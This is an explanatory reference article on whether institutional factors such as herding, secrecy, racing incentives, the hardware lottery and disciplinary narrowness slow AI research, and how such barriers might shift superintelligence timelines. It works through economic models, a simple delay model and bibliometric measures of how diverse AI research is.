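# Are institutional barriers to AI research temporary, and when might superintelligence arrive?

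## What does it mean for institutions to hold AI research back?

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Nobody has built one as of December 2026, though leading AI companies are openly trying. Forecasts of when they might succeed mostly rest on computing power, data and the difficulty of the remaining technical problems. Some researchers argue that the AI research community itself also slows progress, by drawing on too few disciplines and ideas and collaborating too little across borders. If they are right, when superintelligence arrives depends partly on whether that community changes.

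The definition of superintelligence goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 of a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field people care about. The expert survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes this line, but forecasters often use other definitions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, requires a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the nonprofit forecasting group AI Futures Project, requires the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The group also tracks a lower milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at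 least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Because these milestones differ, a forecast date for one does not apply to the others.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions also vary here. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", a definition based more on jobs than on cognition.

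An institutional barrier is a limit on research progress that comes from how researchers are organised, funded, rewarded or kept apart, rather than from physics, computing power or the difficulty of the problem. Voss and Jovanović (2023) make some typical complaints in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*. They say that academics gain by publishing, companies by producing impressive demonstrations, and most people in the field by beating existing benchmarks instead of changing them. They also say that almost all the leading experts come from statistics, mathematics or formal logic, which is a complaint about disciplinary narrowness, meaning reliance on a small range of fields, methods or topics. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) adds a complaint about money, which is that even top universities have a fraction of the computing resources of many companies, giving the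 companies an advantage in setting the field's goals.

### What falls outside the definition

Limits on computing power are only partly institutional. The total supply of chips is a physical and economic limit, but companies and universities decide how to divide it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), drew a similar distinction on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He said that some researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked the computing power to demonstrate them. Today, he said, there are "more companies than ideas", because the success of scaling led everyone to do the same thing. He pointed out that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom in 2012, needed two graphics processors. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each used no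 more than 64.

The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had validated it with more and more computing power, and Sutskever agreed. So experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas, still limits which ideas researchers come to trust. Sutskever also has a stake in how much compute research needs, because his company, SSI, had raised $3 billion in total, less than public estimates of what a company like OpenAI spends on experiments in a year.

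Data is a simpler case. Genewein and colleagues observe that models are growing faster than the supply of new human text to train them on, and reforming universities or journals would do little to change that.

Technical difficulty is the hardest to separate from bad organisation, because both can have the same visible effects. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Output per researcher would fall if ideas got harder to find, but also if researchers increasingly duplicated one another's work. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmark of visual puzzles, favoured the second explanation on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024. He said that around 2015 the field had perhaps a thousandth as many people, yet moved faster because they explored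 more directions. Even if the field did move faster then, that does not settle the cause, and the claim itself is open to doubt. Genewein and colleagues put algorithmic progress (improvement in methods that lets a given amount of computing power produce a more capable model) at roughly threefold a year over the past decade, and cite estimates of about sixfold for modern models. Chollet would presumably reply that more efficient language models are not progress towards AGI.

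Institutions could also slow research deliberately. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 by slowing the research timeline, forcing more transparency from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would go further and prohibit the research itself, on the grounds that if governments limited only computing power, better algorithms could make up the difference. Both plans are meant to cause delay, whereas any delay to the field is a side effect when a company stops publishing its methods to protect a lead. Depending on what companies had to disclose, the transparency in the 2040 proposal might ease the secrecy that Chollet complains about, even while the rest of the plan slowed research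 down.

Genewein and colleagues list seven potential bottlenecks between AGI and superintelligence: data, economic and natural resources, the limits of the neural-network paradigm, the rising difficulty of research, the possible inability of AI systems to form new concepts, the problem of evaluating superhuman systems, and deliberate slowdown. They do not list a narrow or divided research community. This omission is weak evidence that people close to the work do not feel held back in this way, because the list is explicitly non-exhaustive and researchers at a leading company may struggle to notice blind spots they share with competitors.

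### Slowing and blocking

The claim that institutions hold AI back contains four separate questions:

1. Does the barrier exist?
2. Does it slow progress?
3. Can it block a needed idea altogether?
4. Will it lift?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. A field might be very narrow and lose nothing, if the approach everyone has crowded into happens to be right. A barrier might also slow research considerably without putting any necessary idea out of reach.

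The difference between slowing and blocking research matters most for forecasts. Genewein and colleagues draw the same distinction for technical bottlenecks, separating frictions, which slow progress, from fundamental limitations, which make it plateau for years. Many critics of the field's narrowness claim that it blocks progress rather than just slowing it. *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* (2020) names thirteen disciplines that bear on intelligence and concludes that no group, whatever its size or funding, can solve intelligence alone. Voss and Jovanović thought that experts with statistical training would find it "almost impossible" to see what AGI requires.

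The best-known current version of this argument comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in November 2025. In DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd'*, a reprint of a New York Times article from January 2026, LeCun describes a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley that leaves little room for other approaches, and predicts that the industry will hit a dead end. Later that year, in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he said that companies cannot leave the "trench" of large language models for fear of falling behind.

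Herding among researchers blocks progress toward human-level AI only if language models lack something that human-level intelligence requires and the herding prevents anyone from supplying it.

The claim that something is missing has decent support. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the standard recipe of training a model and then freezing it will not reach AGI without additions such as the ability to keep learning. But they also describe a large community already working on those additions. Critics have also been wrong before about what was missing. Voss and Jovanović wrote in 2023 that language models fundamentally lack robust reasoning. By 2026, as Genewein and colleagues note, AI had constructed a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. The field reached that result without first turning to the cognitive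 architectures that Voss and Jovanović recommended.

The claim that the herd shuts out alternatives looks weaker. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, which builds "world models" that predict the consequences of actions, has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026). Together with SSI's $3 billion, that puts more than $4 billion of investors' money behind two famous dissenters. These investments make it hard to argue that nobody will fund a rival to the dominant approach. But an unknown researcher with an equally strange idea could not expect the same treatment, so they don't show that the field is open in general.

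### Three answers

One answer to the four questions is that the barriers are real and lasting. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists twenty-three constraints on general intelligence and argues that solving one does not by itself bring the others closer to being solved. It expects the research and institutional effort to take longer than believers in scaling expect.

Another view is that the barriers are real but temporary. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this argument about obstacles in general: important ones may remain, and nobody knows how long they would take to overcome, but the field is good at overcoming them.

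The barriers may be too weak to matter. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that predictions of deep learning hitting a wall have a terrible record. One could infer that the research community, though narrow, has been diverse enough to keep deep learning advancing.

The evidence behind the two more optimistic answers mostly concerns technical obstacles. With AlexNet in 2012, the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 and the language model GPT-3 in 2020, researchers solved problems that had looked stubborn. None of these cases shows a profession changing whom it hires or what it rewards, so applying them to institutional barriers is an inference. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) gives a reason for caution from a neighbouring field, the use of AI for science. Incentives there reward narrow advances in method over the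 patient work of connecting disciplines, and these social dynamics may persist even as the technical limitations change.

### A simple model of the delay

How much time could a barrier cost? The following model is this reference's own illustration and not a published result. Its inputs are round numbers, not estimates. It needs four quantities:

- *R*, the years to some milestone, such as superintelligence, with no barrier;
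- *e*, research efficiency, meaning progress per unit of research effort as a share of what a better organised community would achieve with the same effort;
- *s*, the share of progress that depends on how research is organised;
- *L*, the years until the barrier lifts.

The term *s* is included because a badly organised research community does not slow every source of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress, grows about tenfold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of about 1.5, growing investment about 2.5 and better algorithms about 3. Narrow thinking among AI researchers would mainly slow algorithmic progress, while companies would keep buying chips. The actual value of *s* is a separate empirical question.

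While the barrier lasts, the inefficiency 1 − *e* applies only to the share *s*, so progress runs at 1 − *s*(1 − *e*) of full speed. Each year under the barrier therefore loses *s*(1 − *e*) of a year. If the barrier lifts before the milestone, the total delay is:

delay = *s*(1 − *e*)*L*

If *R* = 10, *e* = 0.7, *s* = 0.5 and *L* = 5, the field loses 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 of a year's progress each year while the barrier lasts, so it runs at 85% of full speed. After five years it has done 4.25 years' worth of full-speed work and has 5.75 left, so it reaches the milestone after 10.75 years, a delay of nine months. If the barrier never lifts, the milestone takes 10 ÷ 0.85, or about 11.8 years. Under these assumptions, permanently wasting 30% of research effort delays superintelligence by less than two years.

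The formula also limits the delay a barrier can cause by slowing research. Since *s*(1 − *e*) cannot exceed 1, that delay cannot yet be longer than the barrier has existed. In the 2024 interview, Chollet said that OpenAI had set back AGI by "probably like 5-10 years" by ending open publication of frontier research and drawing resources into language models. But in the same answer, Chollet said that frontier research had been openly shared only four years earlier. A barrier at most four years old could not already have caused a five-year delay by slowing research. Chollet must have been counting delays still to come, or meant that the field had passed over an idea it needed.

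*R* describes a world without the barrier, which nobody has observed, whereas real forecasts may already include the barrier's effect. The AI Futures Project, for example, starts from the trend in AI performance on a set of coding tasks. Researchers working under today's institutions produced that trend, so it already reflects any slowing, and adding a delay to the forecast would count the barrier twice. In the worked example, a forecaster who extrapolated the current pace would predict that the milestone is 11.8 years away, and lifting the barrier after five years would bring it forward by about one year.

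The model breaks down if the missing ingredient is an idea that the community would never find. It treats progress as a sum, so a gain in one place makes up for a loss in another. If *e* is zero, the part of progress that depends on research organisation stops completely, but the milestone still arrives after 20 years because the other half of progress continues. If superintelligence requires a particular idea, however, no other progress can replace it. More chips and better versions of existing methods would take the field only to the point where it needs the idea. The delay would then depend on when somebody outside the community's habits found the idea, or when the habits changed, and not on *s* or *e*. The pace of progress beforehand would not reveal the problem, because the field could move at full speed until it reached that point.

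## Why might a narrow research community make slower progress?

Economists who study the direction of research have shown how a field can become too narrow even when everyone in it is competent and behaves sensibly. What is best for one researcher's career or one company's profits may not be best for the field. Hardware and training can also narrow a field.

### Why few people work on alternatives

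In *Diversity and Technological Progress*, Acemoglu (2011) considers researchers who can improve either the technology everyone uses now or an alternative people may need later. An inventor profits from an improvement only until somebody builds a better version on top of it. Improving the dominant technology earns money immediately, while improving the alternative earns nothing until people switch to it, and by then somebody else may have built the better version. Users still benefit from the early work because later versions build on it, but the early inventor gets little of the reward.

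A hypothetical example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose any improvement is worth $1 million a year to users, and its inventor collects this money for as long as their version is the latest. Each year, a rival has a 20% chance of replacing it with a version that keeps the old gain and adds a new one. Suppose also that the field will use the dominant technology for ten more years and then the alternative for twenty.

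An improvement to the dominant technology gives users $10 million over the ten years. Its inventor collects in the first year, has an 80% chance of still collecting in the second, 64% in the third and so on, for an expected total of $4.5 million. An improvement to the alternative gives users twice as much, $20 million, but its inventor can expect only $0.5 million, because the chance of still holding the latest version when the switch comes is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

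There is a catch, which is that the 20% chance assumes rivals are already working on the alternative. If they all stay away until the switch, a lone researcher there does rather well:

| | Improve the dominant technology | Improve the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Value to users | $10 million | $20 million |
| Inventor's expected income if rivals work on both | $4.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Inventor's expected income if no rival touches the alternative before the switch | $4.5 million | $4.9 million |

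So neglected research directions offer an opportunity, but only to people who can wait ten years for a reward, which rules out most doctoral students and start-ups. Investors have put billions into LeCun's and Sutskever's companies, which suggests that a few people see such an opportunity in AI.

Acemoglu also suggests that diversity among researchers is a partial remedy. If researchers differ in their interests and beliefs, some will work on the alternative even though the incentives favor other work. On this view, a mixed community does better because some of its members ignore the incentives, not because they are cleverer. A field that recruits people with the same training and tastes would have fewer such people.

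In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that for most of its history, the AI field has herded around popular ideas and explored unfashionable ones too little. Their main example is neural networks, which most researchers ignored for decades. More recently, they say, the transformer has dominated for most of the past decade despite well-known limitations. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in larger fields. If that applies to AI, hiring more researchers could entrench the dominant approach.

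### Crowding and racing

Researchers may also crowd into the most promising problems. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) gives a small example with two researchers and two unsolved problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. A researcher working alone on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it in one period. If both work on it, the chance rises only to 1/2, because they partly duplicate each other's work.

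Over two periods, the pair would produce the most value by starting on different problems, with an expected total of 2.55, against 2.50 if both start on the valuable one. But a researcher whose colleague is already working on the valuable problem can expect 1.25 from joining them and only 0.90 from working on the other problem, so both choose the valuable one. Part of the newcomer's gain comes from lowering the colleague's chance of winning, and the newcomer has no reason to count that loss.

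In this example, the loss from crowding is only 2%. Hopenhayn and Squintani also roughly estimate that, for a whole economy, the best allocation is worth at most about 20% more than the competitive one if researchers cannot move once they have chosen a problem. If that figure applied to AI, and value could stand in for progress, research efficiency would be about 0.83. If half of progress depends on organisation and the barrier lasts five years, as in the earlier worked example, crowding would then delay superintelligence by about five months.

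The loss is much larger in their other estimate, where researchers can move between problems and new problems keep arriving. Competition then delivers only 17% to 28% of the value that the best allocation would. In this version of the model, researchers solve the same problems at the same overall rate under either allocation, so the estimate does not mean that research runs at a fifth of its possible speed. The whole loss comes from moving too many people around whenever somebody solves a popular problem.

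In this theory, an area becomes "hot" because of its expected return, so easy problems can attract a crowd as well as ambitious ones. François Chollet described something similar on the Dwarkesh Podcast when Mike Knoop, who launched the ARC Prize with him, asked why so few people knew about the ARC benchmark. Chollet said that benchmarks catch on when they are already fairly tractable. One group makes some initial progress, and others write papers trying to beat it. Nobody had made that first breakthrough on ARC, so it didn't attract many researchers.

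Crowding is sometimes efficient. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that if switching between problems is free, and twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, everyone should work on the most valuable problem and then move together to the next one. AI probably meets the first condition better than most fields, because much of the same engineering skill and equipment can be used for many kinds of model. It does worse on the second, because competitors who keep their results secret often have to repeat the same intermediate steps, and the leading AI companies no longer publish many of their methods.

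The theory also gives a reason to expect crowding to be temporary. With a fixed set of problems, researchers use up the best ones and then belatedly move into areas they had ignored. This assumes that everyone knows what each problem is worth. Nobody knew in 1990 what neural networks were worth, and researchers who undervalue an idea could ignore it for much longer.

The desire to be first gives companies another reason to neglect difficult work. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) shows that companies race towards easy but less valuable inventions. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) illustrates this with a pandemic in which a vaccine is worth 10, a treatment is worth 6, and whichever comes second loses half its value because the other already exists. Developing the vaccine first produces a total value of 13, while developing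 the treatment first produces 11. Companies may still start with the treatment because it is quicker to develop. In a crowded field, each company has only a small chance of winning the race for the second invention, so it cares mostly about winning the first.

Researchers have more incentive to race when they have more competitors, so a boom speeds research up but also pushes it towards quick results. AI since 2022 seems to fit this pattern. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) connect this kind of race to AI research, and suggest that a sense of urgency may lead AI researchers to choose short-term returns even when they know of better alternatives.

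Bryan and colleagues tried to measure how much racing matters in practice, using data on the drug projects that companies started in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic. They estimate that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines under the socially best allocation. But most of that gap arose because companies could not capture the full social value of a vaccine. When the economists assumed that companies could, only 10.2% of the gap remained, which is the part due to racing.

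The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a treatment makes a vaccine less valuable, while a language model that writes code might make it easier to build and test an alternative to language models.

If races and crowding distort AI research, they are hard to correct, because patents and prizes reward completed inventions and the problem is the inventions that nobody attempts. According to an early abstract of Bryan and Lemus's paper, reprinted by Marginal Revolution (2017), such policies can even leave society worse off than doing nothing. In *Regulating the direction of innovation*, Gans also finds that markets concentrate too much research on the leading path, but he adds that common intuitions about diversification can mislead.

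### The hardware lottery

An idea can also fail to catch on because researchers lack suitable hardware to run it. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the "hardware lottery". As Klinger and colleagues explain, Hooker argues that researchers adopt an idea partly on its merits and partly because suitable hardware, software and data happen to exist.

In this account, deep learning became the dominant approach. Researchers had introduced many of its key concepts between the 1950s and the 1980s, but could not use them at scale until the 2010s, when graphics processors from the video-game industry made this possible. Deep learning's success then attracted money, which paid for more data and computing infrastructure, and these improved deep learning further. Klinger and colleagues compare this to the QWERTY keyboard, which persisted because everybody had already adopted it.

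This complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's main example, because if neural networks needed hardware that did not exist, earlier enthusiasm would have brought the breakthrough forward by less than the decades of neglect suggest. In an interview quoted by Klinger and colleagues, the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum describes backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, as "cool math" that accomplished little until computers became faster. Herding probably slowed the field somewhat, but some of what looks like prejudice was a reasonable response to a method that did not yet work.

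The hardware lottery could be hurting other ideas today. Philip Paquette's *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* proposes that AI systems model neurons individually, so that they can form new connections as they learn. The paper concedes that this would bring a "catastrophic loss in performance" in the short term, because current chips are good at multiplying large matrices and bad at almost everything else such a system would need. A disappointing experiment on those chips would therefore be weak evidence about whether the idea could work on better ones.

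It would not be evidence for the idea either. Paquette also calculated that the largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had about 694,000 neurons, and wondered whether a model with an insect-sized brain could ever master natural language. Later models of the same general design did, without the individually modelled neurons.

Hardware explains little about the best-known disputes of 2026. LeCun's world models are also neural networks and run on the same kinds of chips as language models. The hardware lottery mainly disadvantages methods that depart more radically from current ones, and it could do so for a long time because companies keep designing chips for the methods that already dominate.

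### Distant ideas and the burden of knowledge

Many important inventions combine ideas that developed separately. Klinger and colleagues point out that deep learning came from combining computer science and neuroscience, and that AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search, a much older technique for looking ahead through possible moves. If a field's minority traditions die out, its researchers have fewer ideas to combine.

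A small experiment shows how a neglected approach can still contribute. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that searches for short, human-readable programs to explain the examples in a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's benchmark, and cost $0.000035 per puzzle. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone.

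This is decent evidence that symbolic methods can still be useful when computing power is scarce, as it is under the contest's rules. It is weaker evidence about the frontier, where companies can spend vastly more on each puzzle. AlphaGo also fits poorly with the argument made by critics of the field, since DeepMind, a leading AI company, combined the two traditions itself. Recombination requires somebody to keep the old ideas available, and a library or a few enthusiasts may be enough for that.

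People may find it increasingly hard to know enough to combine distant ideas. In a 2009 paper on the "burden of knowledge", the economist Benjamin Jones argued that each generation of inventors must learn more than the last before it can contribute anything new. He predicted that inventors would respond by studying longer, specialising more narrowly and working in teams, and found evidence consistent with this in data on individual inventors.

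If this applies to AI, then part of the field's narrowness would survive any reform of funding or hiring. No change to a grant programme would let one person master neuroscience, linguistics and chip design. Teams can pool what their members know, but somebody in the team still has to notice that two distant ideas fit together. (An AI system that had absorbed the literature of every field would not face the same limit, so the burden may last only as long as humans do the research.)

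The burden of accumulated knowledge in AI still seems light. Dwarkesh Patel noted on the podcast that students created MMLU and MATH, two benchmarks that the whole field adopted. This suggests that newcomers can still make important contributions without first mastering a large body of earlier work.

Paquette takes the worry about distant ideas further, claiming that no group can solve intelligence alone. He believes that intelligence is inherently social and a system cannot acquire knowledge just by reading a lot of data, because words get their meaning from interactions between people. Since the study of intelligence also draws on many disciplines, he calls for broad collaboration and "a culture of transparency rather than secrecy".

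Even if Paquette is right about the disciplines, the conclusion does not follow. A wealthy company can hire biologists and philosophers, and it might not need to if its systems can learn from what those experts have written. Paquette denied that they could, but later language models have acquired a great deal of usable knowledge from text.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against bringing in more specialist knowledge is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human expertise. In chess, massive search beat programs that tried to encode what grandmasters understand. In speech recognition and computer vision, learning from data replaced hand-built knowledge of sounds and shapes. The lesson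 is bitter because building in expertise usually helps at first and researchers find it satisfying.

If Sutton is right, a shortage of linguists does not hold AI companies back much. Concentrating on a general method that improves with computing power could be the fastest way to make progress, and much of the diversity that critics want would distract from that work.

But the bitter lesson is a poor defence of herding. Klinger and colleagues recount that researchers in the 1980s built expert systems that encoded human specialists' rules. Neural networks, the general method that eventually won, survived because a minority kept working on them. The lesson is much more an argument against adding human knowledge to AI systems than against exploring more methods. It also does not imply that language models are the right general method. Sutton has since criticised them for imitating human text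 instead of learning from their own experience.

One can accept the bitter lesson and still think the field is too narrow. This view is more modest than Paquette's, because it implies only that AI may need a few more research programmes, and the people running them could come from the same departments as everyone else.

### Did OpenAI set AGI back?

Chollet claims that OpenAI delayed AGI by five to ten years through secrecy and a rush into language models. In the June 2024 interview, he called language models an "off-ramp" from the path to AGI, so he counted most of the money and talent going into them as lost to AGI research.

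The complaint about secrecy is well supported by economics, since companies that hide their results will repeat each other's work. Knoop pointed out in the same conversation that the papers announcing GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had left out the technical details, whereas open sharing had produced the transformer. He described secrecy as a bet that a single company, rather than the wider community, would make the next breakthrough. Chollet added that companies had tried ARC, got bad results and published nothing. But openness also has a drawback, because everybody can copy the latest success. Some secrecy may lead companies to explore different directions.

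The complaint about resources is weaker because the supply of researchers is not fixed. By Chollet's own figure, the field has grown roughly a thousandfold since 2015. Even if only one researcher in a thousand now works on something other than language models, that is as many people as the entire field had in 2015. They may still struggle to get computing power or attention, but the hype brought far more people into the field than it could have drawn away from other approaches.

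In the interview, Chollet said that existing technology had reached a plateau and that ARC required new ideas. Knoop expected the benchmark to take years to solve. The most promising work they discussed came from Jack Cole, an independent competitor who had reached about 35% on ARC by letting a small language model keep learning while it worked on each puzzle. Chollet liked this approach because it addressed what he saw as a key limitation of language models, that they could not adapt to anything new after training.

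Six months later, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC when given a very large amount of computing power, above the ARC Prize's goal of 85%. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. As he had argued, the field had needed something beyond bigger models, but OpenAI, the company he blamed for the delay, supplied it by building on a language model.

Chollet changed his emphasis accordingly, arguing in a mid-2025 talk that simply scaling models up had run its course and that the field was moving towards systems that adapt to new problems (reported in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*). He also said that falling computing costs had largely driven the breakthroughs of the 2010s. That fits poorly with his earlier explanation that the field moved fast in those years because people explored more directions. In *Benchmarking Agentic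 Intelligence* (2025), he still maintained that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, had "plateaued on true generalization".

During 2025 he also shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, which would put it around 2030. If OpenAI had really set the field back five to ten years, AGI would otherwise have arrived between 2020 and 2025. Few people would defend that, so he seems to have meant the original figure more as an expression of frustration than as an estimate.

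ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Chollet could reasonably reply that these systems succeed because they rely on much more than pretraining. Even so, it has become hard to call the research that led to them an off-ramp.

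The circumstances that made the 2024 claim plausible no longer hold, but Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, still used it in October 2026 to criticise the industry's "overindulgence" in language models. The part about secrecy remains more plausible, because OpenAI's success on ARC does not show how much sooner an open community might have succeeded.

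## How narrow is AI research, and who decides what it studies?

Computer science papers have grown steadily more alike since 2015, but AI papers cite about as wide a range of disciplines as they did in the early 2000s. Both findings can be true because researchers define and measure breadth in several ways.

### Measuring breadth

The most common measure is Shannon entropy, which is higher when a field spreads its work evenly over many topics:

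H = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is a topic's share of the papers, and the sum runs over all topics. Using natural logarithms, a field with four equal topics has H = 1.39. If one topic grows to 70% of the papers and the others shrink to 10% each, H falls to 0.94, the same as for a field with about 2.6 equal topics. The field still covers all four topics, but its effective variety has fallen by roughly a third.

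Entropy ignores how different the topics are. Four ways of training a language model count for as much as four unrelated approaches to intelligence. Rao-Stirling diversity corrects for this by including the distance between topics:

Rao-Stirling diversity = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ

The distance *d*ᵢⱼ runs from 0 for identical topics to 1 for unrelated ones, and the sum covers every pair of different topics, in both orders. The two measures can give very different pictures of the same field:

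| Mix of topics | Entropy | Rao-Stirling diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal topics, all unrelated (distance 1) | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| Shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10%, all unrelated | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Four equal topics, all closely related (distance 0.2) | 1.39 | 0.15 |

How narrow AI research appears depends partly on how researchers measure the distance between topics. Klinger and colleagues treated topics as close if they often appeared in the same papers.

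Another approach is to compare the number of citations within a research community with the number expected if researchers ignored the boundaries between communities. If 30% of papers are about computer vision, then by chance 30% of the citations in vision papers would go to other vision papers. If 60% do, the ratio of observed to expected citations is 2. The highest possible ratio in this example is about 3.3, which would occur if vision papers cited only other vision papers.

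### Are papers becoming more alike?

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, including 440,000 in computer science. They recorded how often each paper used each scientific term, then drew 100,000 random pairs of papers per year and calculated the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two papers in each pair. This distance is 0 if two papers use the same terms equally often and 1 if they have no terms in common.

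The average distance barely changed in physics and mathematics, but in computer science it fell almost linearly throughout the decade. AI writing tools can't explain the decline, which began years before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues think the field is converging on deep learning and generative AI.

They may be right, but some of the decline could come from more standardised writing. Biomedical papers also seemed to be converging, but most of the decline disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases on matters such as licensing and author contributions. They did not filter the computer science papers this way, and those papers have become more standardised too. The share that follow one common seven-section template rose from 1% to 19%.

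A larger problem is that the data cover all of computer science, and AI has grown to make up much of the field. Suppose the average distance is 0.90 between two AI papers and 0.98 for any other pair of computer science papers. If AI grows from 20% of papers to 60%, the overall average falls from 0.977 to 0.951, even though AI research is as varied as before. So the study is good evidence that computer science is narrowing, but weaker evidence that AI research is.

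*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". That number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, or 19% of that year's papers. Papers on diffusion models, the technique behind most image generators, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Machine translation, once a central topic at the main language conference, has been flat since 2022.

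Attention has concentrated quickly on language models, but the conferences also grew greatly. Excluding language-model papers, there were about 8,400 papers in 2022 and about 16,100 in 2025, so research on everything else nearly doubled even as its share shrank. The count probably misses some papers that rely on language models without using the keywords, and many of the remaining papers use transformers for other purposes. Even so, there is little sign here that language models have drawn people away from the rest of the field.

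Khanbayov and Kurban also devised a test to identify topics that are about to surge. Applied to 2025, it picks out reasoning, AI agents, language models that handle images, language models that look up documents, and world models. World models are LeCun's preferred alternative to language models, so mainstream conferences are evidently not closed to his approach. The test is rough, though. In a trial on past data, only 27% of the topics it flagged went on to surge, compared with 13.5% of topics overall.

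### Shared methods, separate literatures

AI researchers still mostly cite their own community. In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) built SciTraj, a collection of 32,559 papers on language, vision and machine learning, with 573,126 links between them. In 2022–2024, papers in each community linked to others from the same community 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as chance would predict.

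Software created most of these links from the text of the papers rather than from their citations. It looked for sentences in which a paper stated a limitation, proposed future work or made a similar claim, and then linked that paper to others with related content. It linked other papers only because their abstracts were similar. Since researchers in the same community share a vocabulary, this method would tend to exaggerate the separation between communities. Muntakim and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 138,049 real citations and got slightly lower ratios, of 2.0 to 2.3.

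Given the size of each community, those ratios imply that about 82% of citations in language papers went to other language papers, compared with the 41% expected by chance. For machine learning and vision, the figure was about 65%, compared with roughly 30% by chance. Language papers cited vision papers at only 6% of the expected rate. The exception was vision researchers, who cited machine learning papers slightly more than expected.

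Some of this is good practice, since someone who builds a better vision system has to compare it with earlier vision systems. The collection also contains only AI papers, so a citation to a neuroscientist would not show up.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, measured the range of disciplines that AI papers cite. For each of 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, they calculated the entropy of the cited disciplines, which is higher when citations are spread more evenly across more disciplines. It averaged about 1.9 in machine learning and about 1.5 in the other subfields, and hardly changed over the period. If they used natural logarithms, 1.5 is equivalent to citing four or five disciplines equally.

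They also mapped the papers in two dimensions by the similarity of their text. In 2000–2009 the subfields formed separate patches. By 2020–2024 the patches had merged, and vision and language, which used to be far apart, were touching.

Both results need some caution. Reducing text to two dimensions distorts distances, and later periods have many more papers to fill the gaps. The discipline labels are so fine-grained that computer vision and information systems count as separate disciplines. Some labels also look wrong. According to them, research on web search draws heavily on computational mechanics, a branch of engineering. Li and colleagues conclude that AI increasingly absorbs ideas from other disciplines, but their entropy figures do not show an increase.

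Their citation ratios are mixed as well. Self-citation fell from 2.0 times the expected level to 0.4 at the general AI conferences, but rose from 4.1 to 6.2 in vision. (These ratios are not comparable with those from SciTraj, because Li and colleagues based the expected number only on how many papers each subfield has. A subfield whose papers simply contain more citations gets a higher ratio.)

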